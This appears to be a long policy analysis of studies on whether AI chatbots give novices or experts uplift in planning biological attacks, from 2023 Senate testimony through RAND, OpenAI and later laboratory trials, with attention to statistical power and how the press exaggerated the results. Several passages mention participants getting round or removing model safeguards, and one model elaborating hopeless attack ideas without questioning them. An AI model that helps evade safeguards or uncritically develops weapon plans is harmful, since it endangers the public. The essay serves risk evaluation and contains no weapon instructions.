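*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), given to a Senate forum that December, describes more fully how the consultancy tested the model for Anthropic. Staff with advanced degrees in microbiology or virology wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because a chatbot's answers can vary. The models answered almost every question correctly at least some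 of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always.

Gryphon also tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, using more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought the same study would probably have found a low risk if done a year earlier, and that a year later, models that could truly help an attacker might already be on the market.

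This is the best public support for the extrapolation in Amodei's testimony, because it is a measured trend rather than a single result. But the trend covers a year at most, which is a short period from which to project two or three years ahead, and better answers to an expert's questions do not necessarily mean more help for a novice who doesn't know what to ask.

Casagrande acknowledged that the tests could not show whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a chatbot supplied it better than a search engine or a library. Nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to find out.

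The statement also gave early results from RAND's controlled study, on which Gryphon had collaborated. Casagrande wrote that teams with a chatbot had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams without one, but the scientific side no better. He called these results preliminary because there were few teams. In the final report the next month, Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a chatbot, a less alarming result than the one senators had heard.

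### How the qualifications got lost

Amodei's warning changed between Anthropic's research and the newspapers. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the effects were probably small in 2023, but that risks from models without safeguards might become real in two to three years "rather than five or more". Amodei left out the estimate that the effects were small, but in his written testimony he kept the other qualifications, including that the warning applied to models without safeguards, and his strongest description of the danger was "substantial risk".

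Amodei was less careful when he spoke. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a record of the hearing, shows that his opening statement repeated the written sentence almost word for word but dropped the clause about guardrails. The omission is forgivable, since he went straight on to describe Anthropic's safeguards and ask for a policy response. But under questioning he said that the biological risks were "likely to come in two to three years", which is a stronger claim than saying there is a substantial risk. Near the end he told senators to focus on 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". This time he included the condition about guardrails, warning of a really bad time if nothing was in place to restrain what people could do with AI.

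Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had read the testimony beforehand. In his opening remarks he said that a number of the witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and added, "It may be shorter." The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* said Amodei feared new bioweapons "in as little as two years". This was accurate, since two years was the near end of his range, but the sentence omitted that the range extended to three years and that the warning assumed missing guardrails.

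Amodei told the senators that the risks from the open models released so far were "relatively limited", and that he was concerned about where such models were heading. Llama 2 had come out a week earlier. His reassurance about the existing models got little attention.

Later experiments bear on whether he was right about the timing. In early 2025, a few months before the period he had predicted, Anthropic ran small controlled studies with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that the model helped novices somewhat in one study, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

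The MIT classroom exercise fared worse than the testimony. Its paper disclosed the exercise's weaknesses in the methods section but not in the abstract. That September, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues published a policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, through the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. They cited the exercise to support the idea that some models might materially help people develop biological weapons. Their wording was cautious, but readers could not tell that the evidence was an hour-long class with no control group unless they checked the citation.

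The Decoder, a technology news site, dropped the remaining caution in its headline, *AI chatbots allow amateurs to create pandemic viruses*. Nobody in the class had created anything, and Soice and colleagues had made a prediction about what chatbots would do once scientists identified a suitable virus. The article also called the exercise a "field study by Cambridge and Harvard Universities", apparently because the writer mistook MIT's address in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for the English university.

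OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* accurately cited both MIT papers as evidence that people could get models to share relevant information. One principle of OpenAI's own study was to measure a model's risk by how much it improved on existing resources.

### The audit by 1a3orn

In November 2023, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn posted the most thorough contemporary criticism on a forum popular with safety advocates. 1a3orn checked whether the biology citations in the paper by Seger and colleagues supported restrictions on open models.

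1a3orn applied two tests. The first was whether the information would be hard to get without a language model. If a search engine or textbook supplies it just as well, taking away the model achieves little. The second was whether lack of information is what stops would-be attackers. If the real obstacle is skilled laboratory work, a better explanation won't overcome it.

Both tests are reasonable, and the marginal-risk framework that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024 requires much of the same evidence. In a later review of research on AI and biological risk, Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues set a similar standard, calling for a sound account of how a model could increase the danger and a robust way of testing it.

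According to the audit, none of the cited work passed. The strongest evidence was Anthropic's, but nobody outside the company could examine the data. Much of the rest traced back to the MIT classroom exercise. The hackathon paper, which appeared while 1a3orn was still writing, also lacked a control group. 1a3orn concluded that the field was closer to advocacy than to science. 1a3orn blamed Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded much of the research, for supporting work that would reach the same answer whatever the facts.

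The audit was right about the evidence on the models of 2023 but less fair to the policy paper. 1a3orn presented the paper as a case for banning powerful open models, but Seger and colleagues had recommended something milder. They wanted developers and governments to recognize that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and developers to assess the risks before deciding. They said in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were already too risky, and they made no prediction about the next generation.

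When commenters pointed this out, 1a3orn admitted having paid too little attention to the difference between current and future models. But 1a3orn reasonably replied that Seger and colleagues described dangers from models that might be far in the future, then recommended steps that governments and developers should begin soon. Distant dangers can justify early action, especially modest steps such as testing a model before release, but they are a poor reason for an early ban. People who feared a ban therefore had some reason to want a clear distinction between current and future models.

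The accusation about funding was the weakest part of the critique. A commenter at an organization supported by Open Philanthropy said that, to their knowledge, the foundation had never asked for work on a particular subject, except for projects the researchers had mostly proposed themselves. The foundation had also funded the institute where the author 1a3orn cited for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a weapon was based. A funder can still bias a field by choosing whom to support, but that differs from paying for a fixed conclusion.

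### What the researchers conceded

A co-author of the hackathon paper replied on the forum in a personal capacity, accepting some of the criticism, including the complaint about the missing control group, but standing by the argument about future models. The co-author thought the study, even with its flaws, justified temporary regulation while researchers did better evaluations. 1a3orn doubted that the rules would be temporary, since regulators are cautious and some campaigners already wanted the limits to tighten over time.

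A commenter from SecureBio, the nonprofit where several of the authors worked, agreed that none of the papers showed that current models increased the risk, and hoped to see the hackathon repeated with a group that had no model. The commenter added that there was some confusion, even among the authors, about whether the papers were meant to show an increase. If the authors weren't sure what they were claiming about current models, a legislator reading the abstract was unlikely to work it out.

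The same commenter argued in partial defence that biosecurity specialists often hold evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, so their public papers may understate what persuaded them. The commenter acknowledged that a person can misread secret evidence just as easily as public evidence. 1a3orn replied that organizations seeking laws on the basis of secrets have to be above reproach, and that they should make their public reasoning easy to check, say what would prove them wrong, and pay people who disagree with them to test it.

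1a3orn made the stronger argument in this exchange. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the hackathon's list of key information, but it doesn't explain the missing control group. Researchers can keep the items secret and still report how many of them participants found with and without a chatbot.

Other commenters defended the research by saying that no serious person thought current models were a major biological danger. This defense was accurate for Seger and colleagues and largely accurate for Amodei, but it is harder to apply to Soice and colleagues, who wrote that their results "demonstrate that artificial intelligence can exacerbate catastrophic biological risks". One commenter also reported that one of the hackathon paper's authors had claimed that same week that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth.

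A supporter of open models identified a weakness in the sceptics' case, too. This commenter argued that AI was becoming more useful for many kinds of work and that there was no particular reason weapons should be an exception, so "chatbots can't help" was a losing argument in the long run. Paper and electric light also help bioterrorists, but nobody proposes to ban them, so the commenter asked whether AI was more useful for making weapons than for things in general. Another commenter thought it made more sense to ask whether a given class of models would help attackers more than defenders. Neither MIT exercise was designed to answer either question.

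Some sceptics also made alarming forecasts. One thought it quite possible that fears about bioweapons would lead governments to ban open models more capable than GPT-4 within two years. This sceptic cited the study of open models that President Biden had ordered and a new requirement that companies report how they protected their model weights. The United States never imposed such a ban.

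## What the first controlled studies found in January 2024

In the last week of January 2024, RAND and OpenAI published studies comparing people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet, which the 2023 experiments had not done. Neither study found a statistically significant difference between the groups. How reassuring that is depends on how big a difference the researchers could have detected, who took part, and which model versions they used.

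### Twelve teams at RAND

Mouton and colleagues formed 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, in which the attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had a chatbot, each based on a different model. Mouton and colleagues called the models LLM A and LLM B without naming them, and said they dated from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task. Ideally, a team had a strategist, someone with relevant experience in biology and someone who knew language models well.

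Eight judges, four from biology and four from security, rated the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met for two days to debate their first scores and then scored the plans again. Because an attack needs both the biology and the operations to work, the researchers combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product. A plan with 5 for one and 1 for the other gets 2.2, compared with an ordinary average of 3.

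Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, slightly below the 3.52 average for teams with only the internet, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Teams using LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams using LLM B scored 0.56 lower. The judges did not rate any plan as satisfactory. The final results did not confirm the operational advantage that Casagrande had reported to senators. The chatbot teams scored only 0.31 points higher on operations and 0.75 lower on biology, and neither gap was significant.

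The chat logs suggest some reasons. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. LLM B refused less often, but its users needed several attempts to get an answer and more time to check it. One team that reported getting the information it needed from LLM B received the lowest score of the twelve.

RAND also ran three extra teams. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or chatbots, which made them the closest match to the amateurs in the advocates' warnings. Both had a chatbot, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the three lowest scores of all 15 teams. No similar team worked with the internet alone, so nobody can tell how much, if at all, the chatbots helped them.

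The third extra team was skilled at getting around safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all. Judging by the logs, it earned this score through diligent reading of academic papers, not through the model. The score may also be too high, because only four judges marked the plan and they skipped the joint discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

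Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had access to a chatbot. Large differences between teams can hide a modest effect of the chatbot, which made the experiment less sensitive. They judged that planning such an attack was beyond the models of 2023, but admitted that they had not measured how far beyond. The next generation might have fallen just short or still been far from capable. They wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

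### A hundred people at OpenAI

OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. It recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Participants had up to five hours for five research tasks covering successive stages of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had tested Anthropic's model and worked with RAND, wrote the tasks and the marking schemes. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

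Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy scores by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students on a ten-point scale, compared with peers who didn't have it. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students, though this may partly reflect the length of typical chatbot answers. People with GPT-4 were not faster and did not find the tasks easier. OpenAI found none of the differences statistically significant.

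The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so their results don't establish that it helps experts more than beginners. Experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, and they used it under supervision at a secure site. Students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10 per cent of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with 1 per cent of the experts'. The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or because their model rarely refused.

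The students had a median age of 25, and OpenAI found them more educated and experienced than it had expected, so they were not really amateurs. On two of the five tasks, students using GPT-4 reached the level of experts working without it. This hints at what the advocates feared, but with only 25 people in a group, it could be chance.

Other features of the design could have hidden some of GPT-4's help. A few people who had the model never used it. As Walsh pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, participants who missed an early step also got no credit for later ones, so someone who found nearly everything could score about the same as someone who found nothing.

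### How a real effect can go undetected

If a school gave tutors to a randomly chosen half of its pupils, the two halves would rarely get exactly the same average exam score, even if the tutors were useless. Researchers therefore calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they found. By convention, they call the result statistically significant if that would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as RAND's 0.22 points 64 per cent of the time.

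A result that misses the 5 per cent significance threshold may mean that the tutoring had no effect, or that the school tested too few pupils to detect one. Statistical power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. It depends on the number of people tested and on how much their scores vary (the standard deviation).

With 25 people in each of two groups, researchers who want an 80 per cent chance of a significant result need a true effect of about 0.8 standard deviations:

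(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/25) ≈ 0.8

Here 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold, 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance, and the square root from the size of the groups. If exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks, the tutors must raise the average by 8 marks for the effect to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected. A 5-mark improvement, which most parents would gladly pay for, would be missed about six times in ten.

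OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. It had limited the number of participants partly because of cost and time, and partly because each such experiment teaches more people where to find dangerous information. Small trials remain common for this kind of question. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an AI model launched almost three years later, includes a small trial whose result was also "not statistically significant".

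RAND had even fewer units to compare, because the judges scored teams, not individuals. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point, but their figures imply that this was the smallest *observed* difference that would have counted as significant. If chatbots had truly added 1.0 point, the study would have missed it about half the time. The true effect had to be about 1.4 points for an 80 per cent chance of detection. The researchers also thought that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. That was probably too low, since the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, and (1.0/0.22)² is about 21.

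The same figures give a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. It runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. RAND's result is therefore compatible with some hindrance, no help, or a moderate amount of help.

### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two groups of people, which makes 50 possible comparisons. If a tool has no effect, 50 independent tests with a 5 per cent threshold have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^50). OpenAI guarded against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 50 tests, the threshold for each would fall from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

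The correction prevents false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. With 25 people per group and a threshold of 0.1 per cent, a study would miss even an effect of 0.8 standard deviations about two-thirds of the time.

OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if the researchers had tested nothing else. This became the main objection to the study. Walsh explained that the null result depended on the correction for multiple comparisons, and that without it readers would have concluded that the chatbot could help people who wanted to create biological threats.

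Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, made the objection most forcefully. He argued that the correction is meant for studies in which a scientist tries many unrelated comparisons and reports whichever one worked. OpenAI, he said, had one obvious question from the start: whether the model made people more accurate. He thought that the researchers had understated the danger, probably by accident, and that the results should worry people.

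Marcus was right that total accuracy was the natural thing to test. But OpenAI had treated accuracy as one of five outcomes, and critics who choose the most striking outcome after seeing the results create the problem that the correction for multiple comparisons is meant to solve. Naming the main test in advance avoids this, and Marcus did ask for a larger study with a single preregistered test.

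Some of his other arguments were weaker. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of the 25 without it, and he suggested that GPT-4 might have made experts four times as likely to succeed. Chance alone would have put at least four of those five high scorers in the GPT-4 group about 17 per cent of the time. He also noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1-in-32 event. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain a few stronger biologists would tend to lead on several of them.

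OpenAI interpreted the results more cautiously than either the headlines or Marcus did. The researchers thought the research version of GPT-4 might help experts find information, but they didn't know whether gains of that size mattered. They also pointed out that the usual statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in a safety test missing a danger may be far worse. That is a good reason to question the correction they chose. Their point is also hard to reconcile with their best-known sentence, that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift". The gain of 0.88 was their best estimate, and in such a small study the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower.

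### The people and tasks left out

The advocates' warnings were mainly about untrained people, and the most worrying versions assumed a model without working safeguards. Neither study compared untrained people with and without such a model. RAND's two inexperienced teams had ordinary safeguarded models and no control group, and OpenAI's students had the safeguarded GPT-4. The only participants given an unrestricted model had doctorates in biology.

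This gap mattered most for the argument about open-weight models, because the MIT hackathon had shown how cheaply people could remove safeguards. Mouton and colleagues said they had not examined models that were fine-tuned or had no guardrails. They thought such models might be less capable at the time, but that later ones could be more capable and less restricted. OpenAI's study came closer to testing such a model by using an unrestricted GPT-4, though for security reasons the model had no web browsing or data-analysis tools.

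Neither study included laboratory work. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) knew of no experiment that connected information from a chatbot with the later steps of an attack. This omission could favour either side, because a planning study ignores failures in the laboratory but also misses the danger from a model that is good at diagnosing failed experiments and adds nothing to a written plan.

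The two studies were also not fully independent, because Gryphon worked on both. It supplied 18 of RAND's 45 participants and helped design the exercise, and it wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks. Peppin and colleagues noted that it had taken part in most of the published studies of this kind. Gryphon had the right expertise, and there is no sign that it favoured one result, but if its staff misjudged which knowledge matters to an attacker, the mistake could have affected both studies.

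### Which claims the studies refuted

Despite these limits, the studies were strong evidence against the boldest claims about the chatbots of 2023. Even if the true gain were 0.8 points, the largest consistent with RAND's data, it would raise the internet-only average only to about 4.3. On RAND's scale, a plan that scores 4 has multiple flaws and needs more work. If chatbots had already made bioterrorism easy, teams with up to 240 hours of combined work should have done much better. In OpenAI's study, few people scored 9 or 10 on any task except the first, with or without GPT-4.

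OpenAI's researchers also found that dangerous information, including step-by-step methods, was easier to find online than they had expected. Since bioterrorism has nonetheless been rare, they inferred that the main obstacle was more likely to be access to a laboratory or expertise in the relevant science. This undercuts a common premise of the warnings, that a lack of information was what stopped attackers, and supports 1a3orn's complaint that the advocates had not shown it to be true.

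The studies are weaker evidence against modest help than against large help. Someone might initially think it equally likely that chatbots do nothing and that they raise performance by 0.8 standard deviations. After a null result from one test with 25 people per group, that person should lower the probability of the boost from 50 per cent to about 17. If the boost in question is 0.5 standard deviations, the probability should fall only to about 38 per cent. Advocates could therefore still suspect a moderate effect, but they could not cite the studies' low power as evidence for one.

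*Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay posted on a forum popular with safety advocates, argues that if a model fails a test of dangerous abilities, "it's probably safe", whereas a pass leaves room for argument about whether the model could help in the real world. That reasoning is sound when a dangerous model would certainly pass the test, but less so when a trial is so small that a helpful model would often appear to make no difference.

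The two experiments did little to weaken conditional warnings about later models. OpenAI's result is roughly what one would expect if Amodei and Anthropic were right that the models of 2023 gave only limited help. The experiments provided a baseline for Amodei's forecast but did not show a trend. Testing the forecast required trials with newer models, such as the one in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which novices gained substantially on computer-based tasks.

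### How "no significant difference" became "no risk"

RAND itself took the first steps towards overstating its result. Mouton and colleagues had compared only written plans, but in the abstract they wrote that the models "did not measurably change the operational risk" of an attack. This was a claim about attacks, though still limited to measurable change. DailyAI quoted a RAND title that replaced "measurably" with "meaningfully". In its 25 January newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), RAND dropped the adverb and wrote that chatbots were "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack", which suggested that they "do not increase the operational risk".

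The newsletter did say that research should continue as the technology evolved, but results from 12 teams could not establish that chatbots are "not capable of helping." Even OpenAI's researchers, who were careful about their own numbers, described RAND as having concluded that language models do not increase access to information at this time.

The word "significantly" caused a different confusion. In statistics it means that chance alone would seldom produce the result, while in ordinary English it means "by a lot". NSCEB staff cited RAND's report for the statement that language models "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon". A policymaker would naturally take this to mean that the increase is small, but RAND's study was too imprecise to show that. ITIF used the same ambiguous word in its April article.

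Semafor kept the small positive result of OpenAI's study in its headline, *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*. In *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, the education company DeepLearning.AI correctly reported that the gains of 0.88 and 0.25 were not significant, but then treated them as zero, saying that GPT-4 had provided no more information than a user could find by searching the web. It welcomed this finding as an antidote to "AI alarmists".

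Academic reviewers also made mistakes. Peppin and colleagues were open about the small samples and did not rule out danger from later models. But they wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found "a non-significant increase in risk". RAND had found a slight decrease, and their table also listed an Anthropic study that reported a minor uplift of unclear significance. They concluded that current models "do not pose an immediate risk". That may well have been true in December 2024, but most of the experiments they relied on had tested models from 2023.

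RAND could have prevented much of this by publishing the range along with its conclusion. Its newsletter might have said that plans made with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale, give or take about one point. Readers with no training in statistics could see from that sentence that the chatbots of 2023 did not transform anyone's planning but might still have helped a little.

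## What later studies say about the bioweapon warnings

RAND and OpenAI tested chatbots that companies soon replaced, so their results could not show whether the warnings of 2023 were wrong or merely early. In later studies, much stronger models helped both novices and trained biologists with difficult biology tasks done on a computer. But in the one large laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, novices with the models were no more likely to finish the work than those with only the internet.

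### Companies stop ruling the danger out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The company's safety policy reserved these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons, including biological ones. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 provided this level of help. The company had not shown that it did, and called the safeguards "precautionary and provisional".

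OpenAI took a similar step that July, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability, also as a precaution. In December it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

These ratings reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic thought the danger was probably small, and in 2025 it added safeguards because it could no longer be sure of that. Neither those safeguards nor the null results of 2024 prove whether the danger is real.

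Part of the evidence for Anthropic's decision came from a small experiment. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute (July 2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, listed no such trial for the other six companies it examined.

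In their review for the research group Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that the internet-only baseline was 25 per cent and that Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times the baseline, or 125 per cent. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so outside readers could not tell whether a score that high was possible.

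Scores on public tests were also rising. SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in spring 2025. Its questions, often with images, are about fixing problems in laboratory work and were meant to be impossible to answer by searching online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of them. A year later Anthropic (2026) reported a score of 57.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

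Ho and Berg considered this test more informative than the other common ones, but even a good score on it does not show whether an amateur could use the answers.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested what novices could do with AI models. Ten people without science backgrounds answered hard written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, typically did one longer computing task each, either with models or with only the internet. Participants with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the virology test they scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for novices without models and 22.2 per cent for experts who had only the internet.

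The researchers said that, overall, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeated the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and odds are right answers divided by wrong ones. By the researchers' own figures, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17, or about 3.4-fold.

That is still a large effect, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 12 to 27 per cent with a model. Even so, the novices with models got more than 80 per cent of their answers wrong.

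The exception among the eight sets is worth a closer look. On a long virology design task, novices with models scored 53 per cent and novices without them 58 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that described the method. They suspected that this had removed the hard part, which was finding the right source. If so, a model's advantage over the internet may depend heavily on how good a document the person already has. (The researchers had also left out part of the instructions by accident, and some models refused to help, so this result is shakier than the others.)

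The abstract also overstates a finding about safeguards. It says that 89.6 per cent of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information, but according to the body of the paper, they gave *no indication* of difficulty in their written responses. Participants who didn't mention an obstacle may never have met one, and many of the questions would not have triggered a refusal.

One result suggests the experiment understated what the models could do. On most of the tests with comparable data, the best model working alone beat novices using models. The novices often failed to get the best available answer, or got it and didn't trust it.

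### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that, unlike the research above, required hands-on laboratory work. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

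If the model made no difference, at least three of the four successes would fall in its group by chance about 26 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledged that the study was too small for statistical significance. Another problem was that experts helped people who got stuck. The paper also reports three successes for the internet group after a second attempt, although its own account adds up to two.

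*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

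The main test, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in completion rates, from about 10 percentage points lower with a model to about 7 points higher.

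In a survey before the results, biologists, other specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had forecast success rates of 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without. The interval excludes a gain that large. Respondents had overestimated both the novices and the models. Critics had first accused advocates of the same error two years earlier.

So few people finished that the main test provided little information about smaller effects. If models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, written by the team that ran the trial, says that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

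### What the interval in the laboratory trial allows

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a person with AI was 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval).

If 20 in 100 novices would complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28 would complete it with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52. That range includes a moderate hindrance, no effect, and a more than doubled success rate, but a tripling is unlikely. The researchers put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5 per cent.

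The researchers called the likely effect "modest", which fairly describes 28 but not 52. Their analysis deserves less weight than the main test because they devised it after seeing how few people had finished.

Other results also favoured people with models. When asked to keep cells alive and growing, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of people without models, a difference just short of statistical significance. The gap was wider and significant among those who attended nearly every session, though excluding dropouts can bias a comparison. People with models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of 22 steps. However, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

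The trial also measured only part of what an attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so nobody had to obtain materials or avoid attention, and they did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. These conditions probably made the work look easier than it is. But the trial may also have understated how much AI helps. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for the AI testing organization METR (2026) that many people may be slow to learn how to use models well, and that 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. That explanation has only weak support, because people who uploaded more images, or used the models more, did not do significantly better at the one task where the researchers could check this.

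### The sceptics and the replies to them

Peppin and colleagues had complained that no experiment followed a chatbot's information through to the later steps of an attack. Ho and Berg criticized the tests that companies ran on newer models on similar grounds. They argued that written tests can't measure hands-on skills and barely address the difficulty of getting access to a laboratory. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons.

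Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding its safeguards, because nobody could rule out the danger. They also answered part of the sceptics' case by pointing out that expert virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories.

They had said that physical trials were probably needed, and when Hong and colleagues ran one, the results favoured the sceptics. SecureBio and RAND then re-examined the records. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked at a task in which participants had to choose materials on a computer before using them in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made the laboratory work look like the obstacle.

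But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and their notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on work could be as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56). The 29 may also have been more capable, in which case the rest might not have done as well even with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models had often given bad advice and that the 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes.

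This weakens the argument that laboratory skill will protect the public however good the models become, but it is still a prediction about what a new trial would find. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that models answered biology questions better than before but still struggled to complete a computer-based DNA design task from start to finish.

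In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) drew on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells growing without a teacher, which surprised the researchers. But if novices can learn such skills from videos, the danger without AI was greater than people thought, and AI's share of the danger is smaller.

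### Trained biologists with the newest models

Many of the experts who spoke to Transformer worried less about novices than about people who already had skills, such as a disgruntled virologist. Anthropic tested a version of this concern for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Six had only the internet, ten also had the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards.

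Graders looked for 18 kinds of critical failure, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than the internet-only group's, while those written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. No group did that well, and even the best protocol had two critical failures. Mythos Preview working alone as an agent averaged 4.0, about as well as the biologists using it.

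Groups this small make comparisons between models unreliable. In an earlier trial under slightly different conditions, biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those who later used its successor. Anthropic also acknowledged that carrying out a protocol is much harder than writing one.

In another exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to devise catastrophic scenarios. Outside graders found no plan that was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model would elaborate a hopeless idea without questioning it. More than a dozen specialists also tested the model directly. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time.

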